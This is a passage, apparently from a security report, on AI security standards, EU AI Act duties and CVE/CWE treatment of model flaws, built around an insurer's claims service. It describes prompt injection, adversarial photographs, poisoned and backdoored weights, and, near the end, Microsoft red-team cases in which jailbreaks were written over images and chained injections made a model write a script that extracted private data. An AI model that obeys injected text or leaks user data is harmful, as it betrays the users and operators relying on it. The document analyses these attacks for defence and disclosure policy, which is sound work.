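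NIST has two projects that adapt something security teams already use. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a general list of results that an organisation should achieve, such as knowing what assets it has and being able to recover from an attack. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies that framework to securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that criminals carry out with AI. Only the first of these three areas is about attacks on models. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email and sends it to the insurer's staff, the third area covers it, but the threat is conventional and a company with no models would face it too.

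The other project deals with individual measures. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. According to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays will cover components such as training and test data, weights and configuration settings. For example, a general control might require an inventory of the system's parts, and an overlay could require the inventory to include every training set. NIST plans overlays for five uses. The insurer's classifier seems to fall under using and fine-tuning predictive systems, and its language model under adapting and using generative ones. Two other overlays are for agents, one for single agents and one for agents working together, and the fifth is for developers.

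Anyone searching for these documents needs both their old and new names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST therefore renamed the overlays from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, and the profile's page now uses the name Cyber SI Profile. Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old titles.

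The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from a trade association, explains that ETSI built its standard on this code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The standard has 13 principles, arranged in five phases from design to the disposal of old models. Some of its provisions are ordinary security under another heading, such as controlling access and planning for incidents. It also requires a published policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities. Others add something that a general standard would be unlikely to mention:

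- A developer that takes training data from public sources must document where it came from. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date, so that the developer can check whether a reported poisoning affected its own data.
- Training data that isn't public may be present only in the environments for training and development. The engineer who copies the insurer's photographs to an open experimental server would probably breach this.
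- Developers should log changes to system prompts, because a changed prompt can alter the system's behaviour without any change to its code.
- They should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

The most important addition is that a developer who can't resolve a threat has to tell the system operator, and the operator has to tell its users. Ordinary software needs this rule much less often, because its maintainer can usually send a patch. The language model's supplier can't fix prompt injection for the insurer, but a clear warning would give the insurer a reason to restrict what the model can read in the customer database.

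These documents have reached different stages.

| Guidance | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA's multilayer framework | 2023 | Published, and ETSI's 2025 standard cites this edition |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held working sessions in April and May and is still reviewing comments |
| SP 800-53 overlays | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | NIST's page lists no complete draft as of 20 October 2026 |
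| UK code of practice | January 2025 | Voluntary, and the basis for ETSI's standard |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1, December 2025 | Adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it |

Of the five, ETSI's standard is the most practical for the insurer now. It is finished, distinguishes requirements from recommendations, and assigns most provisions to a named role. NIST's overlays may prove more detailed and would suit a company that already manages its security with SP 800-53. But NIST had planned to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, so it would be unwise to wait for them.

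### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns guidance into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category it defines by use. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The fifth paragraph of that article covers both kinds of threat. It begins with a general duty: the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. An intruder who edits the weights with a stolen password is clearly such a third party. The paragraph then turns to "AI specific vulnerabilities" and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks of several kinds:

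- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

This list doesn't follow the mechanism test throughout. The Act doesn't limit "confidentiality attacks" to queries, so the phrase could also cover a thief who downloads the weights. "Model flaws" isn't a type of attack. The list doesn't name prompt injection, although a hidden line in a letter is arguably an input designed to make the model err. These gaps shouldn't matter much to a provider, because an attack outside the list may still fall under the general duty. The list mainly prevents a provider from arguing that passwords and patches are enough.

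The general duty does not excuse the insurer from considering threats from its own customers either. The garage owner is in one sense an authorised user because he may upload photographs, but nobody has authorised him to change how the classifier grades a dented door. Interpreting the duty to exclude him would make the reference to adversarial examples almost pointless.

The claims service probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not settling car insurance claims. If the same insurer used a model to price health policies, Article 15 would apply to that model. The insurer may well want one standard for the claims service and the pricing model, since they would share a storage server and a security team.

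The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in a database of new laws, lists cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems among its subjects. Anyone drafting a compliance plan should therefore use the amended text, such as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes.

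### How product-security rules count towards the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It applies whether or not a product uses machine learning. It probably doesn't cover a claims service that the insurer builds only for its own use, but it would cover a company that sells damage-grading software to insurers.

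Some products fall under both laws, and Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act reduces the duplication. A high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product meets the essential security requirements in the first part of an annex to the Cyber Resilience Act and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in the second part. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

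The summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) covers only the first two conditions, which makes the route sound easier than it is. The third condition means that a manufacturer can't rely on a good patching record while ignoring data poisoning. According to the AI Act's Recital 77, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, the risk assessment under the product rules should also consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including through data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Compliance with the general product rules can count towards the ML-specific duty only if the manufacturer has applied those rules to ML-specific threats.

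This arrangement does not cover accuracy or robustness, which could be awkward. In SEI's example, a people counter that misses someone in a winter hat is insecure at a guarded door but merely inaccurate in a pharmacy queue. If the system were high-risk, the manufacturer might use the Cyber Resilience Act to show that it had dealt with the security problem, but would have to address the inaccuracy directly under the AI Act. The same photographs of people in hats could serve as evidence for both. Taylor Wessing notes that products covered by both laws follow the AI Act's assessment procedure, so manufacturers don't need a second one.

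One product requirement fits learned behaviour badly. On the basis of its risk assessment, the manufacturer must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. For a photo decoder, this means installing the corrected version before release. Taken literally, the requirement might rule out almost every image classifier, since researchers know how to find adversarial examples for them and nobody knows how to remove the weakness completely. Under a more workable reading, the manufacturer has to show that an attacker couldn't use the weakness effectively in practice, for example because a human assessor reviews every large claim. It is not yet clear how regulators will read the requirement.

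The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as employment, credit and health insurance by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman.

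A provider in the first group therefore has nine days, from 2 to 10 December 2027, in which Article 15 applies and the shortcut doesn't. Before the amendment, the gap would have been more than 16 months. A company that planned to rely on its product-security paperwork still needs evidence on poisoning and evasion ready by 2 December, even though nine days will hardly change its engineering. Most of the people who can produce that evidence are in the machine learning team.

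## Reporting flaws in models and in the software around them

Suppose two researchers report flaws to the insurer, and each wants a CVE identifier. One has found a flaw in the open-source library that runs the insurer's models, which lets a malformed request make the library execute the sender's code. The other has altered a photograph of a scratched door so that the classifier grades the damage as severe every time. The library flaw will almost certainly get an identifier, but the second report will probably start an argument about whether CVE records should cover models at all.

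### What a CVE record is for

A CVE record gives a vulnerability a number so the researcher who found it, the maintainer who fixes it and everyone who has to install the fix know they are discussing the same flaw. In notes from a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), one speaker pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether a company should deal with it first.

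The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE identifiers, and many of these are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. CNAs must follow the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules define a vulnerability as either a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or anything that lets someone violate a security policy. The second part is like the outcome test, so a flaw can qualify however it works.

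CWE lists types of weakness, such as SQL injection, while CVE lists particular cases, such as a search page in version 4 of some product where SQL injection is possible. A CVE record has to name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE identifier. A CWE entry doesn't have to name a product, so it is much easier to write one about a weakness that nearly every model has.

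### Filling in a record for each report

The table shows what a CNA could enter for the two reports. The version numbers are invented.

| Entry | Flaw in the serving library | Photograph that fools the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | The library | The classifier, the downloaded model it started from, or the whole claims service |
| Affected versions | 2.0 to 2.3 | The current weights, and perhaps earlier ones |
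| Harm | An attacker runs code on the server | A claimant chooses his own grade |
| Type | Running code from untrusted input | CWE-1039, failure to handle adversarial inputs |
| Fixed version | 2.4 | None |
| What other companies should do | Install 2.4 | Nothing, since nobody else has these weights |

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rules list machine learning as an example. The lack of a fix should not stop it from assigning one. If it still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the problem by name.

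A bigger obstacle is that CNAs should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available, and the insurer trained this classifier for its own use. The researcher could reply that any customer can use it through the claims app. This reply has some merit, because the programme does number flaws in services that run only on a supplier's machines. An earlier edition of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), has a special tag for such flaws, and EchoLeak got a record although Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. But winning this argument would achieve little, since only the insurer can do anything about the photograph.

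Suppose a software company sells the same classifier to 40 insurers. The product is clearly public, and all 40 would want to know about the photograph, but it is hard to decide what counts as one flaw. CNAs should give separate identifiers to flaws that a supplier can fix independently, and a single identifier if they aren't sure. If the company retrains the classifier on the researcher's photograph, the next version may grade that picture correctly and still fail on ten thousand others. A cautious CNA would probably assign one identifier to all of these failures, and its entry might never list a fixed version.

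Another restriction applies to models that look for attackers. Under the 2026 rules, getting past "inherently imperfect" detection shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. (The 2024 edition's example of an exception was a product that explicitly claims to detect a pattern but fails to do so.) This affects spam filters and fraud detectors more than the damage classifier, which doesn't look for attackers.

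There are few precedents for reporting flaws in models, and they are inconsistent. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares two of them. Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE record, CVE-2019-20634, because an attacker who collected enough of its scores could build a copy of the model and test emails on it. A flaw in Cylance's malware detector received only a vulnerability note from CERT, the SEI centre that coordinates reports. The two were possibly treated differently because Proofpoint could address its flaw with an ordinary software change, by revealing less about its scores.

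### NVIDIA's argument against identifiers for models

NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, an article on its developer site, that the photograph shouldn't get an identifier, even if 40 insurers use the classifier. NVIDIA supplies AI software and models as well as chips, so it has an interest in whether the public record lists flaws under models or under the software around them. That interest is mixed, because identifiers for frameworks can apply to its own software too.

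NVIDIA would have a CNA ask two questions about any proposed record for a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and remedy it, instead of restating a kind of attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA believes the answer to both questions is almost always no. Extraction, membership inference and evasion work against any model that an attacker can query freely, so NVIDIA treats them as properties of machine learning in general. It wants applications to limit queries and filter outputs, and would assign any identifier to an application that fails to do so. It treats code hidden in a pickle file as a flaw in the framework that loads the file, which is consistent with the mechanism test.

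The question about failure is the weaker of the two because the answer depends on what the model's function is. The classifier failed on the doctored photograph if its job is to grade damage, but not if its job is to multiply pixels by weights and add up the results. NVIDIA takes the second view, saying that the model "applies its parameters as trained". But a program with a buffer overflow also does exactly what its code specifies, and the overflow still counts as a vulnerability.

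NVIDIA supports its view with a comparison to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data one bit at a time by sending crafted queries through an application. The database works as designed, so the flaw is in the application that let the queries through. NVIDIA argues that a model fooled by an attacker is likewise working as designed, and that the application should have controlled access or detected the hostile input.

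The comparison overlooks that a database gives programmers a safe way to use it, the parameterised query, while nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a photograph. Under the CVE rules, when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, each careless implementation gets its own identifier if a safe way to use that functionality exists. If no safe way exists, the CNA must assign a single identifier that covers them all, which in this case might put the identifier on the classifier. The insurer could make its own use fairly safe by having a human assessor check every severe grade, and NVIDIA's view that the flaw is in a claims service that pays without checking would then fit better. But the insurer bought a classifier to avoid most of that checking. A CNA might also decide that a rule written for software and specifications doesn't extend to weights.

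NVIDIA also describes CVE records as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The programme's own rules don't require a fix. They cite CVE-2004-2761 as an example of a record for a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as computers got faster, which affected every product using it. Still, users of an old algorithm can switch to a better one, but an insurer can't buy an image classifier that has no adversarial examples.

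NVIDIA's best argument is the remaining one, about uniqueness. Users can already assume that a classifier is open to adversarial examples, so a record of this would give them no new information, and a few thousand such records would make the useful ones harder to find.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned. Users can identify and delete a specific backdoored file. If the model that the insurer downloaded turned out to have a backdoor, a record with the file's name, version and checksum would let every other company that downloaded it check its own copy. The CVE rules also let a CNA treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to be malicious. Even here, NVIDIA thinks that checking where a model came from is often the better tool. Those checks help before a download, but a company that has already installed the file needs to be told about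 the backdoor.

### Proposals for separate reporting

*Position: Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, which uses figures from June 2025, starts from much the same observation as NVIDIA: virtually all models have potential vulnerabilities of known kinds, so there is little point in collecting them one by one. But it reaches a very different conclusion. It argues that reporting on AI security should centre on incidents, because nobody knows well enough which of these weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and how. It also argues that adapting the existing processes for either cybersecurity or AI harms is "doomed to fail".

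Bieringer and colleagues argue, in part, that a flaw in a model is harder to verify than a flaw in code. Anyone can inspect the flawed lines in a public library, but an outsider needs the model's weights to reproduce the doctored photograph's effect, and the owner usually keeps them secret. Bieringer and colleagues suggest finding the root cause and demonstrating it on a different, public model. This might work for the photograph, since the same picture often fools more than one model. They concede that finding the root cause may be hard or impossible, for instance when nobody can prove which training samples caused a behaviour.

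A researcher who reports a flaw in code normally gives the maintainer some time to fix it before publishing. With evasion, there may be no fix to wait for, and attackers can generate new examples with every query. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which suppliers can use when they next harden their models. Claims departments at several insurers could pool doctored photographs this way, though they would have to remove number plates and names first.

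They also want each report to establish whether the attacker exploited the AI or got around ordinary security. Practitioners often don't separate the two, and may record only that a model leaked. That entry is almost useless to an insurer choosing between a limit on queries and a second login step.

The position paper's claim that adapting CVE is "doomed to fail" is too strong, because nobody has tested the system it proposes against an adapted CVE. The CVE rules already tolerate several of the differences the paper lists, such as weaknesses that suppliers can't fix. Its argument for incident reports is more convincing than its argument against adapting the existing system, and a company could send an incident report to one place and request a CVE identifier from another.

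Cattell and colleagues would instead broaden what can be reported. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, whether or not it affects security. SEI's people counter tends to miss people in winter hats. Under this definition, that could be a flaw in the pharmacy as well as at the guarded door, if the counter's documented scope included counting them.

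Under coordinated flaw disclosure, the developer publishes an extended model card, which states what the model is and isn't for. Someone who finds a problem reports it against that card, and automated checks try to reproduce it. If the reporter and the developer disagree, an independent panel decides. A developer could avoid reports by writing a very narrow card, so the scheme also lets the scope grow to include common uses that the developer didn't foresee. One of the proposal's three authors comes from AI Village and the other two from Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and would have to work under such a system.

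Models are expected to make some mistakes, so a single wrong answer isn't a flaw. Suppose the company that sells the damage classifier knows it misgrades 5% of photographs, and customers submit 10,000 a month. That makes about 500 wrong grades a month, and a researcher who reports all of them tells the company nothing new. But if the company picks 100 correctly graded photographs at random and the researcher's method changes the grade on 80 of them, he has found something the 5% error rate doesn't explain. Cattell and colleagues make the same point about spam filters, where a repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting but a missed email usually isn't.

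### When a record would help

Suppose the researcher finds a printed pattern that makes version 3 of the company's classifier grade almost any car as severely damaged, much as the yellow sticker does for a backdoored model. The 40 insurers that use version 3 could act on the identifier, although by NVIDIA's reasoning it would add nothing because all image classifiers can be fooled by some pattern. The insurers could search old claims for the pattern, send new photographs that contain it to a human assessor, and ask the company when version 4 will be ready.

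Ordinary software also has classes of flaws that nobody has eliminated. People keep finding memory errors in large programs, and CVE records still list them one by one because each has its own affected versions and its own fix. The comparison isn't perfect, since correcting a memory error removes it, while version 4 of the classifier will probably be vulnerable to some other pattern. A record of the current pattern would still be useful for as long as fraudsters know it.

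So a weakness that all models share doesn't need a CVE record for each of them, but a particular way of exploiting one product may deserve a record if the product's users can do something about it. Here is how that would sort some reports:

| Report | What users could do after reading it | CVE record? |
|---|---|---|
| Code flaw in the serving library | Install the corrected version | Yes |
| The classifier has adversarial examples | Nothing they shouldn't be doing already | No, the CWE entry is enough |
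| One doctored photograph fools version 3 | Very little, since a fraudster can make another | Probably not |
| One pattern fools version 3 on almost any car | Search for the pattern, send such claims to an assessor | Yes, if the effect is repeatable |
| A downloadable model has a backdoor | Delete the file | Yes |
| Hidden text makes an email assistant leak files | Update it or restrict its access | Yes, for the assistant |

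However, fraudsters who hadn't found the pattern can learn it from the publication, and unlike a memory error, it may still work long afterward. A supplier should therefore have time to warn its customers privately first. Cattell and colleagues describe a different problem with hosted models. The supplier may change the model without a visible version number, and after the change nobody can reproduce the flaw. A record for such a model would need at least the dates on which the attack worked.

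### What the CWE and CVE programmes have adopted

MITRE has done more to catalogue types of weakness in machine learning than the CVE programme has done to catalogue flaws in models. The most relevant entries are CWE-1039, for failure to detect or handle adversarial inputs; CWE-1426, for failure to check a generative model's output; and CWE-1427, for prompt injection. MITRE added CWE-1426 and updated CWE-1039 in version 4.15 of the list, according to *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*, an article by PointGuard AI, which sells AI security tools.

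CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 concern how an application handles a model's outputs and inputs. If the claims software pastes the language model's reply into a web page unchecked, a CNA can use CWE-1426 in a record for that software and leave out the model. NVIDIA wants the system to work this way. CWE-1039 covers the doctored photograph, but that doesn't oblige anyone to create records for individual classifiers.

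The CVE programme's AI working group was formed in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. Zafran says the group concluded early on that a prompt injection generally shouldn't get a CVE identifier if it only gets past a detector, but could if it produces a familiar security weakness, such as exposed personal data. In the claims service, a hidden line that only got past the filter for suspicious letters generally wouldn't qualify, but one that also made the model disclose another customer's address could.

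Agreement has been slow. The group surveyed its members on which cases should get identifiers, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes of 22 January from the CVE Program (2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covers prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group, like NVIDIA, thought most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and supported adding worked examples to the CVE website.

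The rules that took effect in August 2026 contain no separate test for models. Their sections on recognising and numbering vulnerabilities mention AI only to forbid a CNA from deciding a case solely because it involves AI. A CNA that receives the photograph therefore has to apply general rules about products, fixes and imperfect detection, and two careful CNAs could reach different answers. If a flaw is already public, a supplier can't block a record by refusing to assign an identifier or ignoring the request for 72 hours, because a higher body in the programme then decides whether a vulnerability exists.

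### What AI vendors accept

A researcher who doesn't need an identifier can report a flaw directly to the vendor. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

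The researchers then counted how often those policies placed each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The percentages are based on small counts, so they are less precise than they look.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | All mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by a security goal, such as access to data | 29 | 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 5 | 80% |
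| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | 27% |

The 80% for adversarial examples is based on five mentions, so if one vendor had taken a different view, it would have been 60% or 100%. At most ten of the 264 vendors, or just under 4%, explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection, so the 71% doesn't mean that most AI vendors accept them. The others didn't necessarily refuse such reports. Cursor, which makes a code editor, doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

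Vendors that excluded AI flaws gave reasons much like NVIDIA's. Seven described the behaviour as expected, eight wanted more evidence of harm, and two said they couldn't patch it. OpenAI, for instance, says in its policy that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because nobody can fix them directly, though it accepts reports of them through another channel. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

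The high rate for flaws defined by a security goal suggests that many vendors apply something close to the outcome test. Any report should explain the harm, so the researcher with the photograph should write that a claimant can choose his own payout instead of using the words "adversarial example". But the study doesn't show that this would change a vendor's decision. Many flaws in the top row, such as one customer reading another's data, also occur in software without AI, and vendors may accept them because they are serious and familiar. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier, and vendors were revising them quickly.

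Piao and colleagues found another gap where one company builds on another's model. If a hidden line in a claim letter makes the language model leak an address, a researcher may not know which supplier's model the insurer uses, or whether to report the flaw to the supplier or the insurer. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either accept such reports and forward the relevant ones, or disclose which AI services they depend on and direct researchers to those suppliers. The insurer would do best to accept all reports at one reporting address that both its security team and its machine learning team read. It can forward the report about the letter to the model's supplier and the one about the library flaw to the library's maintainers, but it has to handle the report about the photograph itself because only it can retrain the weights involved.

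## Checking the classification against recorded vulnerabilities and attacks

An analyst who has labelled every threat to the claims service may want to know which kind deserves more of her time. That depends on which weaknesses people find and which ones attackers use. These can differ, because researchers find flaws that no criminal ever exploits, and a criminal can use the same shared password for years without anyone recording it.

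### What the CVE records contain

The most direct evidence on which vulnerabilities people find comes from a workshop paper, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, in which Maugeri (2025) sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
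| Adversarial AI, meaning attacks of the kinds in NIST's taxonomy | 0.52% | 670 |

About two-thirds of the AI-relevant records therefore describe conventional software flaws. Most of the records describing adversarial flaws are recent, because people rarely disclosed such flaws before 2024.

Reading 128,000 records by hand would take years, so Maugeri built a system of several AI agents to classify them. It follows an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent typically proposes a category and another criticises the proposal. Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate for this system, and even a low one could matter a lot because adversarial records are so rare. If the system wrongly put 0.1% of the 126,000 unrelated records into the adversarial category, they would account for 126 of the 670 records there. At 0.5%, they would account for 630.

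Errors in the other direction are also likely. A short CVE description may include a command injection but omit the prompt injection that caused it. Maugeri recommends adding the full text of suppliers' advisories, which would help with this.

The definition of an AI flaw affects the count even more. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, gives yearly figures that add up to 5,513 AI-related records for 2021 to 2025, 2.7 times Maugeri's total. Maugeri presented his results in October 2025, but the missing months can't explain most of the gap. A better explanation is that about half of the flaws in the Trend Micro count, which goes back to 2018, are in graphics processors, their drivers and other hardware. Many of those drivers also run on computers that aren't used for AI.

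The security company Fluency Security counted only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and found four for 2024, all of them prompt injections. Girnus and colleagues counted 1,583 for the same year. An analyst can get very different shares of ML-specific flaws by changing what counts as AI.

Girnus and colleagues also ranked the flaws by type. Cross-site scripting came first with 62 records, followed by code injection with 45 and unsafe loading of files such as pickles with 38. All of the top ten types also occur in ordinary software, which fits Maugeri's result. But only 664 of the 6,086 records they counted (11%) had a type, and a type can leave out the mechanism, as "command injection" did for EchoLeak.

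### Why the catalogue can't settle the proportion

The number of recorded flaws depends heavily on where people look for them. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) counted 239 flaws disclosed in 2021 in software that language model projects depend on, and 200 of them were in TensorFlow. Girnus and colleagues attribute that year's peak to Google's own audits of the library.

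Prizes can have the same effect. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure, with NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server among the targets. Trend Micro, which buys reports of flaws, expects many more findings in such software as a result.

The choice of sample can also determine the answer, because a study of libraries will mostly find flaws in libraries. *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes* (Moia, Meneses and Sanz) examined 719 CVE records from 2019 to 2024 for 93 libraries related to language models. Just over 37% of the libraries had any records, so about 35 libraries account for all 719, an average of roughly 20 each. The other 58 may be safer, or nobody may have examined them closely.

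Weaknesses in models face another obstacle to being recorded. NVIDIA and others argue that they shouldn't get CVE identifiers, and Piao and colleagues found that few vendors' policies mention such weaknesses. If a conventional flaw is *k* times as likely to get a record as an ML-specific one, Maugeri's two-to-one ratio corresponds to an underlying ratio of 2/*k* to 1.

| How much likelier a conventional flaw is to get a record | Conventional flaws for each ML-specific flaw |
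|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2 |
| Twice as likely | 1 |
| Ten times as likely | 0.2 |

In the last row, ML-specific flaws outnumber conventional ones five to one, yet the records still contain more conventional flaws. Nobody has measured *k*, and doing so would be hard because there is no agreed way to count the flaws in a classifier.

The catalogue also omits many conventional weaknesses. It records flaws in products, so it leaves out the administrator password that six people share, the open storage server, and the training folder that everyone in the claims department can change. These omissions push the ratio the other way. Maugeri's figures reasonably describe what the CVE programme recorded, but the insurer shouldn't use them to divide its security budget.

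Growth in the counts is just as hard to interpret. Participants at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum reported that their workloads had increased sharply. A rise in records may partly reflect more people submitting reports rather than more flaws.

### Evidence from outside the CVE programme

Developers often discuss a problem in public long before it gets an identifier, if it ever does. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. Only about 1% contained obvious words such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", but a trained classifier marked 312,868 of them (14%) as related to security.

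The researchers tested that classifier on 100 posts they had labelled by hand, 18 of which concerned security. It scored 0.79 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This is a good result: a classifier that found 15 of the 18 security posts and wrongly flagged three others would score about 0.80. However, one in six of the posts flagged by such a classifier would be unrelated to security, and 18 examples are too few for a precise estimate.

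Nguyen and colleagues then read 753 of the posts and grouped the problems under four themes: system and software, external tools, models, and data. Incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems. Problems with models and data often had no concrete solution.

That again points towards conventional flaws, though the sample favours them because developers post on GitHub when code breaks. Someone whose classifier accepts a doctored photograph may see no error message, and so may not post. The study's definition of a security issue also includes accidental conditions, so not every incompatible library in the sample was exploitable.

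*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 attacks in a data set linked to ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of techniques for attacking AI. The analysis placed 53.6% of the attacks at the model level, 35.2% at the data level and 11.2% at the deployment level. The data set consists of adversarial attacks, so it is unlikely to include a theft carried out with a stolen password. This may explain why the result looks like the reverse of Maugeri's.

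In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) found attacks on models in attack scenarios and ordinary bugs in code repositories. They gathered 89 scenarios from ATLAS, the research literature and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. (The numbers they give for the three sources add up to 88.) Convolutional neural networks, a type of model used mainly for images, were among the most frequent targets. Tidjon and Khomh also examined 854 code repositories, where the most frequent flaws were denial of service and buffer overflows.

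*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) is a larger successor to the earlier study, and two of the same researchers contributed to it. It covers 93 threats, including 55 from research papers and 12 from the AI Incident Database. The earlier study took 13 scenarios from the literature and 60 from the database. If the newer study shows more sophisticated attacks on models, the change of sources could explain it.

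The newer study used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the techniques and vulnerabilities from more than 300 articles. The paper wrongly names the language model GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional network. This error doesn't invalidate the study, but it is a reason to check the sorting by hand. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason. In a test of its scheme for describing AI security incidents, different people identified similar topics, but ChatGPT was of limited use for labelling.

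*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks described as "real-world", mostly from ATLAS, and noted that academics had performed some of them without malice, sometimes against systems in production. Those cases show that an attack can succeed, but not that anyone else would want to carry it out.

The alternatives are limited too. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases and collections as of July 2026 and found that most rely on public media articles rather than reports from victims. One small exception contains 32 incidents that practitioners reported anonymously. Journalists favour events that readers will find strange or alarming, so a chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to be reported than a leaked password at a company that trains models. Bieringer and colleagues expect more reports from victims once laws such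 as the EU AI Act make reporting mandatory.

### What a red team found

Testers who attack a whole product avoid some of these gaps, because they can report a weakness whether or not it qualifies for an identifier. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses before outsiders do. The team had conducted more than 80 operations by October 2024.

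One of them closely resembles the attack on the insurer's photo decoder. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common library for handling video. The testers uploaded a crafted file that could make the server send requests to internal systems it should not have contacted. The attack did not involve the model. Microsoft updated the library and moved it to an isolated environment.

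In another operation, a model that handled both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request over a picture. The weakness was in what the model had learned, because its safety training had covered typed requests better than words inside images.

The most informative operation combined both kinds of weakness. The testers wrote prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data, which revealed the names of internal Python functions. They hid another injection in content the model read, which made it write a script calling those functions. They then ran the script and extracted private user data. An analyst who had tested only the model, or only the software around it, could have missed this attack.

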